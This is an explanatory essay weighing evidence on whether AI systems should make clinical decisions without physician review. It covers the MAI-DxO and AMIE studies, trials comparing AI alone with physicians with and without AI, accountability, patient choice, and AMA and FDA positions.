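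More radically, they argue that where AI alone is consistently better than a physician alone, it is also better than the two together. A person in or on the loop to correct the AI's errors would then probably make its results worse. This reverses a view they attribute to the physician Robert Wachter, that the best care will come from physicians with AI while AI-only care becomes medicine's "economy class".

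epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, describes the evidence behind this claim. In a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. Another finding is that people often distrust advice from algorithms. This "algorithm aversion" appeared in 75% of studies of such advice and was strongest among experts. The argument also fits the formula for review errors, in which a reviewer adds more errors than she removes once the AI is accurate enough.

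The argument makes an exception for radiology, on the grounds that AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. It also leaves out operations and other physical procedures.

Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health (Advisory Board, 2026), which epocrates describes as an AI clinic company. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist, has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Both could profit if regulators allowed care without a physician. That is a reason to look closely at which studies they accept, though it does not make them wrong. They dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair, but one of their own strongest results comes from GPT-4, which is also long out of date.

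### What the MAI-DxO study tested

In October 2026, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* on MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a case step by step. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), existing medical models typically receive all the symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once, whereas MAI-DxO has to gather them. It chooses questions about the patient's history, determines which examination findings matter, orders tests, and orders more if the results are inconclusive. A component called the orchestrator runs this process by simulating a panel of experts working on the case together.

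On more than 300 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, and general physicians with reference materials were right 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

These are large differences, but the study did not test whether a physician should review the AI's answer. No physician used MAI-DxO or any other AI, so nobody knows whether review would have raised or lowered the 83%. The physicians also worked alone. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the study, points out that such cases normally go to specialists or teams, whom the researchers did not include. The 36% therefore measures how well a generalist does without the colleagues she would usually call. The emergency cases are a fairer test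 of ordinary practice, and MAI-DxO still did better on them by 33 percentage points.

Much of the accuracy comes from the language model inside the system. GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt scored 78.9% on the hard cases, and the orchestrator added only about four percentage points. The orchestrator also cut the estimated cost per case, which was $8,400 without it, by about $3,000. The newer GPT-5.5 scored only 72% alone but almost 87% with the orchestrator, which is another reason for a hospital to retest a system whenever its model changes.

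The simulation also "did not establish patient outcomes" (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will get their usual care, and those who consent will also interact with MAI-DxO so that researchers can compare its recommendations with the physicians'. The study should show how the system performs in a busy emergency department, but it will not show what happens when the system's decision takes effect, because physicians will still be treating every patient.

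### AI alone against a physician with AI

A better test of the *JAMA* argument compares AI alone, a physician alone, and a physician with AI on the same task. A supplement to the *Nature Medicine* comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists three such studies. Goh and colleagues ran two randomised trials with GPT-4, one on diagnosis and one on managing patients' care. McDuff and colleagues tested a Google model on hard published cases and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among the first ten.

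| Study | Cases and physicians | Physician alone | Physician with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis) | 6 cases, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (management) | 5 cases, 92 physicians | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 (diagnosis) | 302 cases, 20 physicians | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

AI alone had the highest score each time, which supports Emanuel and his co-authors. But its lead in the management trial was 0.7 points on five cases, which is no real difference. Physicians with AI did better than physicians without it in all three studies, though only slightly in the 2024 trial. The meta-analysis's finding that collaboration makes results worse compares collaboration with AI alone, not with physicians alone. A hospital whose physicians work without AI could improve its results by giving it to them, even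 if using AI alone would improve results further.

The 2024 trial is the most striking because physicians could have scored 92% by copying GPT-4's answers. However, they could use the chatbot as they liked, which is different from reviewing a recommendation. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians with a system built for collaboration scored almost as well as the AI alone. Much of the loss in the 2024 trial may therefore come from how the physicians used the chatbot.

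Physician review could plausibly make results worse on a task where AI alone is reliably better. A hospital has to establish whether AI is better separately for each task, because an average across medicine does not show how AI performs on a particular one.

The term "AI alone" also overstates how independently the AI worked in these studies. The cases were edited accounts of real patients. Someone, usually a physician, had already talked to the patient, examined her, decided which facts mattered and written them down.

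In later studies, the AI does more of this work. Liévin and colleagues had a Google model and primary care physicians treat actors who played patients over several visits. Graders judged 95% of the AI's plans for the first visit appropriate, compared with 72% of the physicians'. But the physicians had to type to the patients in an unfamiliar chat window, which probably hurt their performance. Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the records of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, it named the right diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% for physicians. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of these patients, in whom the model correctly suspected that lupus had inflamed the heart. However, the model saw only text, and its answers did not affect anyone's treatment.

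Newer models have replaced all the ones in these studies, and AI alone would probably score higher today. No one knows how much physicians would gain from working with the newer models, or how much they would lower the models' scores.

### The few studies with real patients

Google tested AMIE, its conversational medical AI, with 98 patients at a clinic and published the results in *The Lancet* in October 2026. AMIE took each patient's history by chat while a physician watched and could intervene. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a chat for the safety reasons set beforehand, though they corrected or added to as many as six chats. With no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3% at the 95% confidence level. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison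 group, and was funded by Google's parent company. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits* (Yesil, 2026) reports that human doctors wrote better treatment plans than AMIE. The study therefore supports letting AI take a history under supervision, but not letting it choose the treatment.

A study of virtual urgent care also looked at actual visits. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* objects that the study covered mainly simple respiratory and urinary complaints, and that the physicians who judged the answers were not blinded. The AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of the cases, even though most were simple.

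Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, makes a broader objection to the *JAMA* article. Hospitals have spent decades measuring whether staff follow good procedures, and have learned that doing better on such measures does not always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial he cites from Kenyan primary care clinics, a language model that advised clinicians improved their documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the share of patients whose treatment failed. This is a good reason to distrust exam scores, but it counts against both sides, because the Kenyan clinicians were using AI as an assistant, which is the arrangement the AMA prefers.

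To settle the question, researchers would have to assign real patients to AI alone or to a physician with AI, and count how many got better. If treatment failed in 4% of patients when a physician used AI and in 3% with AI alone, they would need about 5,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to count severe errors separately. The same *Nature Medicine* supplement describes a test of 31 language models on real consultations, where the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. A model's scores on other medical tests only moderately predicted how safe it was.

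### The argument for a physician

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can match or beat physicians at some diagnostic tasks. Their October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), is about what happens after the diagnosis. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. Guidelines rest on trials whose participants often differ from that patient, who may have several diseases, live in difficult circumstances or want something the trials did not measure. A good physician will sometimes depart from the technically correct answer, and then "someone must answer for that deviation".

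Parsons and Rodman argue that accountability will remain the physician's role however accurate AI becomes. They say a physician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose", and that one who expects to see the patient again also considers what will happen to their relationship if the treatment goes badly. Both are physicians themselves, and are defending a role for their own profession. Parsons has no financial interest in the work, and Rodman has done unrelated work for Google.

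The American Medical Association (AMA) has taken two somewhat different positions. In June 2026, its House of Delegates adopted policies under which AI should be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". According to the AMA's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, physician oversight is also essential whenever AI is used in patient care. The policies also oppose letting autonomous AI replace a physician's review when insurers decide what to cover.

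The August framework, the American Medical Association's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), is less strict. It lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgment and decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. But the AMA says the aim "is not to preserve every task physicians perform today", and it wants physicians to help define which responsibilities technology can safely support and "where human oversight remains essential". That wording leaves room for technology to perform some tasks without a person reviewing each case. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, was less flexible when he presented the framework to Axios, saying physicians "have to be in the loop".

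The AMA represents physicians, whose income and authority depend on how much of medicine the law reserves for them. Its interest is as direct as the Khoslas', but on the opposite side. The same caution applies to a Sermo survey reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. Of the physicians surveyed, 99% said that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none wanted AI to manage even routine decisions without oversight. The survey shows how physicians would react to autonomous AI, but not whether patients would do worse.

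### Does a better diagnosis settle the treatment?

Suppose a surgeon has removed a patient's bowel cancer. An AI system estimates, with perfect accuracy, that chemotherapy would cut the chance of the cancer returning from 20% to 15%, but that it leaves 10% of patients with numb fingers. These numbers are illustrative.

Let *w* stand for how bad the patient considers numb fingers compared with the cancer returning, so that *w* = 0.5 means half as bad. Chemotherapy is the better choice for her only if the benefit outweighs the harm:

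0.05 > 0.10 × *w*, which means *w* < 0.5

A retired teacher might set *w* at 0.2 and have the chemotherapy, while a professional violinist might set it at 0.7 and refuse. Both would be right, and making the AI more accurate would not reveal a patient's *w*.

Accurate predictions do settle some choices. If a better test showed that chemotherapy would cut this patient's risk from 20% to 5%, chemotherapy would be the right choice for anyone with *w* below 1.5, including the violinist. Many everyday decisions are like this. For example, hardly anyone would want bacterial meningitis left untreated. Parsons and Rodman are therefore right only about choices on which reasonable patients would differ, which excludes much of medicine.

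The example also shows that the missing number, *w*, has to come from the patient. A physician who guesses it can be as wrong as an AI system that ignores it, and an AI system could ask the patient for it. A good physician may also notice things that are harder to put in a formula, such as that the patient is refusing because she misunderstood the risk, or because her husband is in the room. Studies of management reasoning barely test this, because graders score each plan against what experts consider appropriate for the case as written, so a plan that accepts the violinist's refusal could lose marks.

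### Does accountability require approving every case?

Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in the outcome. AI that decides with nobody answerable fails that standard. So does a doctor who has forty seconds for each recommendation and signs them all, because she will answer for the result but has not reasoned about it. Their argument is therefore a poor basis for requiring a physician's signature on every decision. It better supports having physicians approve fewer decisions and think about each one.

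A physician can be accountable for a decision without approving it case by case. An implanted defibrillator, for example, gives a shock within seconds of detecting a dangerous heart rhythm, without a physician's approval. A cardiologist chose to implant the device, programmed which rhythms it responds to, and checks its records at follow-up visits. She has reasoned about the decision in advance and has a stake in it. If the device shocks a healthy heart, the patient knows whom to ask, and the cardiologist can change the settings.

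The comparison has limits, because a defibrillator follows rules that its cardiologist can state. If she let a language model decide which patients with chest pain can go home, she could not predict how it would assess a given patient. She could still take responsibility for choosing the system, testing it, setting its limits and noticing when it went wrong, but she could not honestly say that she had judged the patient's pain herself.

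Command over the system is enough for accountability only if someone will also deal with individual cases when it matters. If the AI sends home a patient who is having a heart attack, that patient should be able to reach a named physician who can read the record, explain what happened, change the treatment and have the system stopped for similar patients. This takes much less work than approving every case, but more than checking monthly averages.

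Having a stake can also distort a decision, as when fear of a lawsuit leads a physician to choose the usual treatment over a better one. The AI's developer also has revenue and liability at stake, but its stake is spread across thousands of patients, so it may tolerate a rare error that would haunt a physician.

### What the patient decides

An adult who is able to make her own decisions can generally refuse a treatment, whoever recommends it. In that sense the patient already makes the final decision, and the physician decides what to offer. People debating whether the physician or the AI should have the last word tend to forget this.

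Whyte asked Axios whether anyone would really want an AI model to treat them for chest pain in an emergency department. Most people probably would not, at least today. But that is an argument for letting patients choose, and some would choose AI for other problems. A man who has taken the same blood pressure tablet for ten years may prefer a $4 renewal by AI, as in Utah, to taking a day off work.

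The patient's choice cannot replace human command over the system. He cannot know how often the AI misses a reason to stop the tablets, so someone has to establish that before he gets the option. Patients also cannot choose freely when their choices harm others. Taking antibiotics for a cold makes resistant bacteria slightly more likely for everyone, and an AI system designed to satisfy patients is a worse gatekeeper than a physician who refuses to prescribe them.

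Patients also have no real choice if the physician costs ten times as much or has no appointments for two months. Wachter's "economy class" would then describe the patients who get AI-only care, even if Emanuel and his co-authors are right that this care is better. However, even an AI system somewhat worse than a physician could help a patient who would otherwise see nobody.

Some patients cannot choose their own treatment. If a patient arrives unconscious, her relatives may know what she would want, but somebody has to judge whether they are reliable and what to do if they disagree. This is a strong reason to keep a physician in such decisions, however accurate the AI's diagnoses are.

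### Who should decide what

If a physician doesn't always have to make the final decision, three arrangements are possible. A physician can decide with advice from AI. AI can decide within limits that physicians set and hand over any case outside them. Or AI can decide every case of a certain kind while physicians audit a sample afterwards. The table compares these arrangements for five types of decision.

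| Type of decision | Physician decides | AI decides within limits | AI decides, physicians audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable patients would differ, such as chemotherapy with a small benefit | Best, if the patient makes the choice | Useful only for explaining the options and their risks | Unsuitable, because an audit comes after the patient has lost her choice |
| A serious diagnosis, with time for more tests | Best for now | Possible for clear-cut cases if trials with real patients support it | Too risky until AI alone gives patients better outcomes |
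| Routine and correctable, such as a small change in an insulin dose | Safe but slow, and review may add errors | Best, if the hospital has tested the limits | Risky, because unusual patients get no special attention |
| Narrow and frequent, such as screening photographs of the eye | Takes time that patients may not get | Good, with unreadable images going to a specialist | Good only if the error rate is low and patients come back for the next test |
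| Needed within seconds, such as a shock for a dangerous rhythm | Too slow | Best | Needed as well, to check the limits |

AI within limits suits more of these decisions than either alternative, mainly because it lets physicians concentrate on the cases that need them. If the urgent-care system's rate held elsewhere, the AI would refer 21 of every 100 patients to a physician and decide for the other 79. This works only if the AI correctly identifies the difficult cases.

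The *JAMA* argument matters most for the second row, where the answer is also most likely to change. Keeping the physician there is a judgment based on current evidence. If a large trial found that patients with suspected heart attacks did better when nobody could overrule the AI, a hospital that insisted on a physician's approval would be harming people for the sake of a principle. It would need a better reason than tradition, such as a patient's own request.

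The FDA is considering a gradual approach. Axios reports that in August the agency issued a discussion paper on assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated. Physicians pass examinations, then treat patients under supervision, and only later work independently. The simulated cases in the *Science* study resemble the examinations, and the AMIE clinic study resembles the first weeks of supervised work.

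Billing may slow the shift to decisions without a physician, for reasons unrelated to safety. Epocrates notes that no billing category exists for care without a clinician. A clinic would therefore have a financial reason to keep a physician's signature on decisions she no longer really makes, and it would be paying for review that doesn't protect patients.

Emanuel and his co-authors also argue for relying on AI alone because physicians lose their skills. That loss is equally a reason to keep physicians practicing those skills, since they have to audit the AI. A clinic with 10,000 suitable cases a year could have physicians decide a random 500 of them before seeing the AI's answer, and resolve any disagreement before treating the patient. This would also give the clinic a running comparison of its physicians and the AI on its own patients.
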